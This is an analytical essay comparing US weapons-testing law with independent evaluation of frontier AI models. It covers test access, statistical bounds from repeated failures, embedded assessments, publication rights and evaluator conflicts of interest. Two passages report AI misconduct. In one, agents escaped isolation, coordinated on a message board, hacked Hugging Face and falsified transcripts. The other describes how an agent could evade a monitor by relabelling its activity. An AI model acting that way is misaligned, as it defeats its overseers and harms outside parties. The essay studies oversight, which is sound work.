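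How much this matters depends on how many programs the new pathway covers. The secretary can designate any acquisition program for it once the department has issued guidance, which was due by mid-June 2026. Programs "relating to software and covered hardware" enter automatically if they begin on or after December 18, 2025. Almost all modern weapons need software, so a broad reading of that phrase would cover most new weapons. A narrower reading is arguable, because section 220 of the same act uses "covered hardware" as a term from the law on buying software. But Congress did not define the term in section 218.

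The two chambers seem to have had different programs in mind. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a pathway for programs that use the software acquisition pathway, an existing procedure for buying software faster. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes one for "new warfighting capabilities," a term that could cover almost anything.

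The first argument for the exchange is that a detailed test plan written years in advance can be out of date when the test begins, while section 218 lets the services change the details as results come in. The section also has the director evaluate data from every phase of a program, including actual use and development, where the director can otherwise only advise. For a program that thousands of soldiers use every day, the director could learn far more from those data than from one formal test. The director can also tell the service early that its strategy will not show whether the weapon works.

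The main objection is that even complete data from a test cannot show how a system performs under conditions the test left out. If the B-52's testers had given a director every byte they recorded, the director would still have learned nothing about the Soviet radars that nobody had simulated. The power to refuse a plan matters most before the test, when the service can still add a jammer or a harder target. A director who can only point out the omission afterward has to ask the service to pay for a second test when the program office least wants one.

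The director also gets less in return than it seems. Section 139(e) already gave the director access to any necessary records in the department. Section 218 adds a duty to collect raw data, including contractors' data, and to keep all of it under government ownership, which partly closes the gap in section 139(e). But the services need a process for independently checking contractors' data only "if needed," and Congress did not specify who decides whether it is needed. Somebody also has to analyze the data, and Hegseth had cut the test office's staff seven months before the law passed.

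The exchange makes sense for a supply-tracking program, because ordinary use will expose its faults and a patch can fix them. It makes much less sense for the software in a jammer or a missile interceptor, which no enemy will test in peacetime. Someone has to create difficult conditions on purpose, and the director can no longer insist on that.

Some senators evidently thought the 2025 wording was too broad. Section 211 of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Senate version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, would replace "relating to software and covered hardware" with a reference to programs under the software acquisition pathway. A new tank with a lot of software would no longer enter automatically. The secretary could still designate it, and the ban on requiring approval would stay the same. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the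 House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. The 2025 wording stands until both chambers agree on one text and the president signs it.

The Senate bill would also give some authority over testing to a new commander if the Pentagon sets up a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to a summary from PolicyRisk, that commander would be the main operational test authority for those systems and could buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment. Giving one commander both the main testing role and some buying authority would partly recreate the arrangement that Congress set out to end in 1983.

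### Who sets the conditions of an AI test

American AI evaluators have no equivalent of section 4171. For unreleased models, they have depended on the developers' agreement. The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

Some rules require developers to bring in outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified external evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The companies' own policies are looser, because the companies decide what is feasible or appropriate. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible," and Anthropic and Google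 DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate."

Most outside evaluators have tested a checkpoint, a saved version of a model, over the internet. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the evaluator's software sends it requests and receives its responses. The evaluator can design the tasks and run the simulated network on its own machines, but the developer controls most of the other conditions.

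The developer decides how much time the evaluator has, because it chooses when to hand over the model and when to release it. It also decides which version the evaluator sees. If training continues after the handover, the public may get a different model from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues note that some evaluators have received variants without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

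*Safeguards* can also sit outside the model. Some developers run programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. In July 2026, OpenAI turned off its cyber classifiers for its own tests of hacking ability. An outside evaluator who wants the same conditions has to ask the developer. Evaluators need the safeguards on to find out what a criminal could do with the released product, and off to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. A report is hard to use if it doesn't specify whether they were on.

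The developer influences the *computing budget* through prices and through rate limits, which cap how much an evaluator may use the model in a given period. Rate limits and the length of access also restrict the *number of attempts*, even though the evaluator appears to choose it freely. Suppose one attempt at a simulated intrusion takes eight hours, the developer allows five days of access, and the rate limit permits two attempts at once. Fifteen attempts fit end to end in five days, so the evaluator can make at most 30, even if nobody at the developer chose or considered that number.

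### How much a run of failures can rule out

The number of attempts matters a great deal when a model keeps failing. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated intrusion. Let *p* be its true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed in a very long series. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others, the probability of ten failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

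A common way to work out what the evaluator can rule out is to find the success rate at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This value of *p* is the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
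| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

After ten failures in ten attempts, the evaluator can say that a model with a success rate above 26 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing every time. This isn't enough to conclude that the model is unable to break in, or even that it would rarely succeed. The evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to lower the 26 percent bound on the success rate to below 5 percent, since 58 leave it slightly above.

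Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has more than a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. A real target might notice the early failures and shut the attacker out, but the attacker could move on to other targets. The number of attempts an adequate test needs therefore depends on who might use the model and how many attempts they could make.

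The same arithmetic applies to weapons. If ten test missiles all hit, the true hit rate could still be as low as about 74 percent. Congress gave the director control over the number of test articles, so a program office cannot decide alone how much uncertainty is acceptable. In the example with five days and two attempts at once, the AI developer has in effect made that decision. Even if the model fails every time, the evaluator cannot get the upper bound on its success rate much below 10 percent.

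More attempts help only if they are independent. If a crashed server in the simulated network makes the intrusion impossible, 59 failures provide no more evidence than one. The same is true if a badly worded instruction misleads the model every time. The bound also applies only to the setup tested. A model that fails with a small computing budget for each attempt might succeed with ten times as much.

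Some benchmarks include tasks that no one can solve as intended. In ExploitGym, for example, a model has to attack a program by using a specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through that flaw. If the true share is 35 percent and each task has one target, a perfect model that followed the rules would score only 65 percent, and a reader who did not know that some tasks were impossible would underestimate the model. An evaluator can avoid such mistakes by having a skilled person complete each task first, or by recording how many steps the model completed before it failed, but both take time.

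### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first one at a frontier AI developer in March 2026. According to a METR notice, one staff member spent three weeks playing the attacker to find weaknesses in part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves.

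The METR evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that an outsider working through an ordinary interface would have missed it. But the assessment was a pilot in which one person could examine only a subset of the monitoring systems. It tested Anthropic's ability to monitor its agents, so it did not measure how well a model can hack.

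The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Many of them got around the restrictions meant to isolate them, communicated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August.

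OpenAI shared about 1.2 million entries from the message board with the investigators, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI let them use its GPT-5.6 Sol model for free to analyze the material and raised the rate limits when they asked. They estimate that this use would have cost about $400,000.

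OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, July 7 to 13, but the difference is small because virtually all the data the investigators reviewed came from July 7 or later.

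The agreement did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR had published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. The agreement left out several of them, including how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

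The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, which may well have been true. Without access, nobody outside the company could test whether the model would behave the same way again. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times.

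Those requests made a large difference. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and at first worked with about 285 transcripts, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied mostly on OpenAI's selection. After two more visits, they had a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

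Even complete data would have had two weaknesses. First, the investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and about 5 percent of the agents under investigation were running the same model. Second, the agents under investigation had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out others. An AI agent that can hack may be able to alter the record of its own test, a problem that the drafters of section 218 did not have to consider with equipment such as field radios.

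### External interfaces and inside access compared

An external interface is good enough for many tests of hacking ability. The evaluator owns the simulated network, keeps the solutions secret from the developer and sees every command the model sends. This arrangement is also cheap and lets several evaluators test the same model at once. But the evaluator has to take the developer's word for what system is being tested. An evaluator in the developer's offices could check records showing which version of the model was running and whether a classifier was blocking some of its work.

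Embedded assessments have a clearer advantage for questions about the developer itself, such as whether its monitoring would notice an agent that broke the rules. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but that outsiders would struggle to verify the copy and it would quickly go out of date. Working on site also makes it easier to follow up on a surprising answer, as the investigators did at OpenAI.

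Evaluators who work on site may overhear or see trade secrets unrelated to their work. But a developer that gives outsiders deep access over the internet has to trust their network security, and a thief who stole their credentials might be able to take the model itself. Charnock and colleagues think on-site access is safer for the most sensitive material if the evaluators use the company's devices and the company limits what they take away. They also acknowledge that the work takes up the time of the developer's staff and of the few organizations qualified to do it.

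These safeguards are reasonable, but some limit how adequate a test can be. An evaluator who uses the developer's computers and works from a list of approved systems can examine only what is on the list. Charnock and colleagues would reduce this problem by giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and by making the assessments continuous. Continuous assessment would suit a model that changes every few weeks, for much the same reason that section 218 suits frequently updated software.

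The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. These are promises by the companies, so the terms are still open to negotiation. Under section 139(e), the test director decides which of the department's records are necessary. Under the terms Charnock and colleagues recommend, a developer could still refuse a request for information, but it would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

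## Reporting to Congress and the public without editing

Even if a test is adequate, rewriting its results afterward can mislead everyone outside the program office. Testers have reporting independence when they can deliver findings that neither the tested party nor their own superiors can alter. The Army's testers lacked this independence when the Pentagon left the Sergeant York's limitations out of its data sheet for Congress.

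### One report for the secretary and the committees

Congress's remedy is section 4171(b)(3) of title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. When operational testing of a major program ends, the test director sends a report to the secretary of defense, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The committees must receive the report "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary did, though the secretary may attach comments.

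Suppose the director reports that a field radio failed when someone jammed it, and the secretary thinks the jamming was stronger than any enemy could manage. The secretary may be right and can write a note saying so, and the committees will read both documents. But the secretary can't delete the jamming results and hide the disagreement from the committees.

The rule has a gap because it compares the committees' copy with the report as the director "originally" submitted it. If the secretary's aides see a draft and persuade the director to soften it before the formal submission, the committees will get the softened version and nobody will have broken the rule. The protection therefore depends on the director's willingness to refuse, and refusing is harder for an acting director whom the secretary can replace at any time.

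The director also writes an annual report on the whole department's operational testing, under section 139(h). It goes to the secretary, the under secretaries, the heads of the military departments and Congress at the same time, by January 31. The director must assess any waivers of testing requirements and may comment on whether the money and facilities for testing are sufficient. In 2016 Congress set the reporting requirement to end in January 2021, then postponed the end date twice and removed it in December 2021, according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk. The January 31 deadline is not always met, as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March 2026.

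The military departments, whose weapons the director judges, have a right to reply, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. Since 2019, the director has had to ask their secretaries for comments on each annual report and print the replies as an appendix. The director sets the deadline. If a department misses it, the director can issue the report without its comments and note the omission, so departments can't hold up the report by failing to answer.

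### What Congress can demand and what the public can read

Under section 139(i), the director must comply with requests from Congress or its committees for information about operational testing. A committee can ask how often a radio failed under jamming, but it can't choose or dismiss the director, or order the director to call the radio unsuitable. In an August 2026 letter published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross say the test office "reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress." That is true only in the sense that the director sends reports to both, since the director, unlike GAO's auditors, doesn't work for Congress.

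Although the director must report to Congress, Section 4171 does not require the director's report on a weapon to be made public. In March 2024 the Pentagon approved the F-35 fighter for full production, a month after the director reported serious shortcomings in it. According to Defense Daily, the public could read that report only later, after POGO posted a redacted copy.

A separate provision, section 122a of title 10, governs publication. It requires the secretary of defense to post on a public website, "to the maximum extent practicable," the reports that the department must by law send to Congress. The secretary need not post reports containing classified or proprietary information, material exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, or anything else the secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. The director thus controls what a report contains, but the secretary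 has a great deal of control over whether the public can read it.

### The restricted editions of 2021 and 2022

The annual reports have disappeared from the internet before. For most of the 2000s, the test office released them only on paper. Tom Christie, who was director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work." Christie favored putting the reports back online, because the law already allowed sensitive material to go in a classified version. By September 2010, the office had posted every report from 1999 through 2009 (Liang, 2010, *DOT&E And The Internet*).

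In December 2021 the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced that some of the report's contents would appear only in a restricted edition, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021). Congress and Defense Department staff could read that edition, which would contain "controlled unclassified information," material that is not secret but that the government does not release freely. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the public edition, released in January, lacked performance data on more than 20 programs, including the Navy's Ford-class aircraft carrier.

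Some of the omissions are hard to explain as security measures. House Oversight Democrats (2022) pointed out that the public edition lacked a basic description of the F-35, which the two previous reports had included. It also left out details of an engine shortage that Pentagon officials had discussed in public testimony. POGO then obtained and released the restricted edition. According to Inside Defense, that edition reported that the F-35 fleet was available for use only 61 percent of the time on average, below the Pentagon's goal, a finding that could interest taxpayers as well as an enemy.

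The military services whose systems were tested also influenced how reports were labeled. In 2021 the Navy directed the test office to mark an adverse report on the new presidential helicopter as controlled, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The Army put the same label on negative test results for Microsoft's combat goggles the following year. The label limited the helicopter report's audience without any change to its text. Section 4171(b)(3) does not prevent this, since the committees still get the full text.

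Congress responded in December 2022 by requiring the director to give it a version of the annual report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls" whenever the main version is classified or controlled. Previously, the director had to provide an unclassified version only if the main version was classified, and a controlled report is technically unclassified. Congress did not specify how much the new version must contain, so the thin public edition of January 2022, from which the office had already removed the controlled material, might have met the requirement.

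Political pressure probably achieved more than the amendment's text. In January 2023 the Pentagon told reporters that the next report would be fully public and similar in quality to the edition for 2020 (Air Force Times, *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public*, 2023).

### The removal of the annual reports in 2026

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. A copy of its *Publications* page saved earlier that month lists a report for every year from 2000 to 2025. The reports are now on a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, the ID card for military personnel and other authorized staff. Amy Henninger, by then the test director, ordered the removal, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*.

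The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). The worry is reasonable in principle. One remark about an unreliable radar may reveal little, but a reader who collects every remark about the same ship over ten years could learn a lot about how to attack it, and AI makes collecting them easy.

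However, foreign intelligence services had had years to copy the old reports before the Pentagon removed them. POGO found on August 17 that the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew their addresses, and it has since posted its own archive. The Pentagon's argument is stronger for future reports, which nobody has copied yet. An official who spoke anonymously to Responsible Statecraft would not clarify whether those would be public.

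Critics see an effort to avoid scrutiny. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Murphy expects the space-based interceptors planned for the Golden Dome missile shield to do badly in realistic tests. The suspicion is understandable, but the timing alone doesn't show why officials did it.

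The legality of the removal is less clear than the critics suggest. POGO says it appears to violate both section 139 and section 122a, and doubts that a desire for security could override them. But section 122a has an exception for national security. The exception requires a decision by the secretary, so it would not cover an order that Henninger gave without one. Warren and Norcross rely on section 139, which requires a version of the report free of dissemination controls, but that version is for Congress, which presumably still has its copies. Even so, it is odd to restrict access to a document that the law requires to be free of such controls.

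Warren and Norcross, both senior members of the minority party on their subcommittees, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and answer their questions by August 26. Section 139(i) requires the director, not the secretary, to answer requests, and it covers those from Congress or a committee without mentioning individual members. As of early December 2026, there were no news reports that the links had been restored.

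The public can still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but that access may shrink too. In late June, the Pentagon asked Congress to let the secretary exempt unclassified information from the act, according to the Reporters Committee, a legal group that defends press freedom. In July, the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 because it considered the contents controlled. A department that decides which information is controlled can therefore stop even Congress's own auditor from publishing.

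An unedited report can still be uninformative. Congress can stop other people from weakening a report more easily than it can make a director write a blunt one. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for GAO and for senators of both parties, told Responsible Statecraft that the annual reports used to show which weapons were winners and which were losers, but mostly no longer did. This is his personal judgment, and he is a longtime critic of the Pentagon.

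### What AI evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators' freedom to publish usually depends on the terms they agreed with the developer for access. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Even unpaid evaluators can face limits on reporting if they work at a developer's invitation. The main exception is evaluators of models that anyone can download, because they need nothing from the developer.

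The first of these limits is usually a confidentiality agreement. If it covers only specific trade secrets, such as training methods, the evaluator can still publish its conclusions. If it covers everything the evaluator learns during the work, the findings are confidential too, and the developer can prevent publication by withholding consent. Developers have some legitimate reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a company has shared them with outsiders.

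A developer's review before publication can improve a report. METR and Redwood Research used two extra visits to OpenAI to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their investigation. But a review meant to correct errors can turn into a negotiation over the conclusions, especially if the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

Redaction rights determine what gets published when the evaluator and the developer disagree. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts by exploiting a flaw in the backup server. A developer with a narrow right to redact could remove the description of the flaw, while one with a broad right could also remove the result, so readers would learn only that the model had been tested.

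The terms Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded assessments resemble the Pentagon's. The developer would see the report first and could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable, and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Detailed reports would appear at least quarterly and list recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would then publish its own response, much like the appendix in which the military departments comment on the test director's work, except that the developer could still remove text from the report.

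These are recommendations, and the companies' own promises have mostly concerned access. Soon after Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators, disputes arose over what the evaluators could publish. Kalkar and colleagues see those disputes as a threat to the evaluators' independence. The conflict arises partly because an evaluator with an employee's access sees more trade secrets than one who tests a model over the internet, which gives the developer better reasons to demand confidentiality. An evaluator that accepts a broad confidentiality agreement in return for deeper access may be able to tell the public less, even if it learns much more.

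Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for making them credible. A shared minimum matters for publication because a single evaluator who insists on publishing can lose the work to a more accommodating rival. If most qualified evaluators insist on the same terms, a developer that wants a veto over publication will have trouble finding a good evaluator. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can still hire an evaluator who doesn't follow it, or hire none.

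A public authority could go further by making the right to publish a condition of an evaluator's license. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators earn a state designation by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods. But the state does not require any developer to use a designated evaluator. If California made freedom to publish part of the test for independence, a developer that objected could go without the evaluation.

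### Findings that could help attackers

The strongest reason to withhold part of a cyber evaluation is that the details may help someone commit a crime. A full report might describe an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, or the instructions that got a model past its safeguards. In its work at Anthropic, for example, the evaluator METR found that one monitoring system covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent could avoid the monitor completely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. Anyone who read that before Anthropic fixed the problem would have known how to evade the monitor.

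The usual answer is to write two reports. The confidential one contains everything, including the steps needed to reproduce the result, and goes to people who can act on it. The public one omits those steps but keeps the conclusion. In METR's case, readers could have learned from a summary that an agent could avoid part of the monitoring with little effort, and the technical details could have followed after the repair. Security researchers already give software companies time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it.

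For public reporting to work, the evaluator has to write the summary. The Pentagon wrote its own data sheets, and they were misleading. A useful summary of a hacking test would give the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and whether the safeguards were on. It would also include the evaluator's opinion on whether the test was adequate, and a notice if the confidential version contained anything that would change a reader's view. None of this would show an attacker how to repeat the intrusion.

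Someone outside the company should also read the full report. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to a developer's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and particularly serious ones to the government if other mechanisms fail. A board can overrule the managers who want to release a model, but it is still part of the company. Giving the report to a government evaluator or a congressional committee would be closer to the arrangement in section 4171(b)(3), although a government office can leak or be hacked, and each additional copy increases that risk.

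Writing two reports does not fully solve the problem. Criminals can still learn which model to use from the bare conclusion that it is very good at breaking into networks. But developers often advertise such skills themselves, so this is seldom a good reason to suppress an evaluator's conclusion. The harder problem is who decides what counts as sensitive. The test office's annual reports were already the version for public readers when the Pentagon restricted them to people with an access card. If a developer alone can decide that a summary is dangerous, it keeps the same veto under the two-report system. An outside referee with security expertise could settle such disputes if the developer did not choose the referee.

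### How blocked reports mislead readers

Developers that can block reports may mislead the public without changing a word of the reports that are published. Suppose evaluators complete ten evaluations, three of them unfavorable, and developers block two of those three. The public sees seven favorable reports and one unfavorable one, so the unfavorable share appears to be 12.5 percent when it is actually 30 percent.

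| Unfavorable reports blocked | Reports the public sees | Apparent unfavorable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 9 | about 22% |
| 2 of 3 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 7 | 0% |

In general, if *u* is the true unfavorable share and developers block a fraction *b* of the unfavorable reports, the apparent share is

*u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*)

With *u* = 0.3 and *b* = 2/3, the apparent share of unfavorable reports is 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5 percent. A reader who knew *b* could calculate the true share, but developers have no reason to reveal how many reports they blocked. Reading more published reports doesn't help either. If developers blocked two-thirds of the unfavorable reports from a thousand evaluations, the apparent share would still be 12.5 percent.

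The public could learn a lot from knowing which evaluations had taken place. Apart from no disclosure at all, the least informative option Charnock and colleagues consider is a statement that a review occurred. If evaluators issued one for each of the ten evaluations, readers would know that two reports were missing and could work out that between one and three of the ten (10 to 30 percent) were unfavorable. They might also ask about the missing reports.

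The public can use the Pentagon's oversight list to see which programs the test director is supposed to be watching. In early July 2026, the director's office still had a public version on its website, dated May 14. When POGO checked in August, the page linked only to a version that required a Common Access Card. If AI developers ran a register of evaluations, they could withdraw it from public view in the same way. Any such register would also have to record each evaluation at the start, before anyone knew whether the result would be embarrassing.

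## Conflicts of interest and who pays for the test

An evaluator who is free to publish may still hesitate to write an unfavorable report if it would mean losing a client or lowering the value of shares the evaluator owns. The risk of such conflicts depends on who controls the money and who gains from the result, as well as on who pays. Suppose a city charges restaurants for their health inspections. The fee does little harm if the city picks the inspector, who earns the same whether or not the kitchen passes. The inspection would be much less trustworthy if each restaurant could spend the fee on an inspector of its choice.

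### Who pays for a weapons test and who stays out of it

Under section 4171(f), as reproduced by PolicyRisk, the costs of the operational test that a major program must complete before full production come "from funds available for the system being tested." If testing a field radio takes a dozen jammers, the money for them comes from the radio's budget. But the program office can't use that budget to hire a friendlier tester, because the armed service's operational test agency runs the test. The Pentagon's test office pays its staff and analysts from a separate appropriation.

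Under this arrangement, programs that need expensive tests pay for them. But this also gives the program office a reason to want a cheap test, because money spent on jammers to test a radio can't be spent on fixing the radio. The director can reject a test plan that has too little funding but can't add money to it.

Subsection (d) bars the contractor's employees from any part in conducting the test. Otherwise, a company technician might retune a drifting radio before the soldiers noticed a fault, without meaning to deceive anyone. Contractor employees may take part only to the extent that the secretary of defense plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. If the Army plans to have the maker's technicians repair the radios in combat, leaving them out would make the test less realistic.

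Under subsection (e), the director may not hire a firm to advise on testing a system that the firm helped to develop, produce or test for the armed services. The director can waive this ban by stating in writing that sufficient steps have been taken to keep the firm impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general then reviews the waiver, and the director must describe it in the annual report.

A contractor that worked on the system may not be involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only work was testing for the federal government. Congress allowed no waiver of this stricter rule, which makes sense because whoever sets the criteria can decide the result in advance. If the radio's maker could count a message as delivered whenever it arrived within an hour, even a badly jammed radio might pass.

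### The Institute for Defense Analyses

These rules create a shortage of eligible experts, since the people who know a weapon best have usually worked on it. The test office has long relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers. IDA's analysts help the office review test plans, work out how many trials a test needs, analyze the data and draft evaluations.

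Federal contracting rules require such a center to have no organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts. In return, it gets a long-term relationship with its sponsor and access to sensitive government and company data that a vendor would seldom see. A vendor that evaluates one company's radio may later want to sell the Army a rival one or work for the company it evaluated, whereas IDA does not sell radios. Section 4171(e) does not exempt research centers, however, so a center that had helped to develop a weapon would need a waiver.

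The status doesn't remove every conflict. In 2006, IDA's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, sat on the board of an F-22 subcontractor while the institute was studying how the government should buy the fighter. Blair resigned, and the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had violated IDA's conflict-of-interest standards but had not influenced the study. A research center also depends on its sponsor, and a defense secretary who dislikes the test office can take away the office's outside help, as Hegseth's 2025 order to end its contractor support showed.

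### How AI evaluators get their money

In AI, the developer usually controls the choice of evaluator even when it pays nothing.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major weapon | The tested program | The law assigns roles to the service's test agency and the test director | Little directly, though the agency belongs to the service buying the weapon |
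| Evaluation commissioned by a developer | The developer | The developer | Fees and repeat business |
| Unpaid evaluation by invitation | Donors, often with free computing from the developer | The developer | Future invitations and access |
| Government evaluation | Taxpayers | The government, though it needs the developer's agreement to test most unreleased models | The developer's cooperation and the goodwill of political superiors |

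Kalkar and colleagues compare commissioned evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave agencies a reason to rate generously, and many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings.

Shopping around for an evaluator can greatly raise a developer's chance of a favorable report, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is borderline, and each of five qualified evaluators has an independent 30 percent chance of judging it safe. If the developer must accept one evaluator drawn at random, the chance of a favorable report is 30 percent. If it can try all five and publish only the report it likes best, the chance of getting at least one favorable report is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 percent.

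METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, but that developers have provided access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

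Free computing is less of a problem than a fee, because nobody can keep it as income, but it still matters who can cut it off. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources behind AI evaluations, treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers. It treats credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model in a six-day investigation. A nonprofit that had to buy that much computing for every investigation could afford far fewer of them.

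### Shares, investors and job moves

An evaluator can have a financial stake in a result without receiving a fee. One who used to work for a developer and still holds $2 million of its shares would lose $20,000 if an unfavorable report lowered the share price by 1 percent. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its equity. SoftwareSeni's *The evaluation trust paradox and independent AI safety verification*, a guide for businesses, lists further conditions that it attributes to METR: pay should not depend on the results, the developer should have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator should disclose any conflicts.

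A rule about individuals doesn't cover the evaluator's backers. Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability, raised money in 2025 from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had also invested in OpenAI. Evaluators funded by donations can have the same problem. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These ties are reasons to disclose who funds an evaluator as well as which of its employees own shares, though they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

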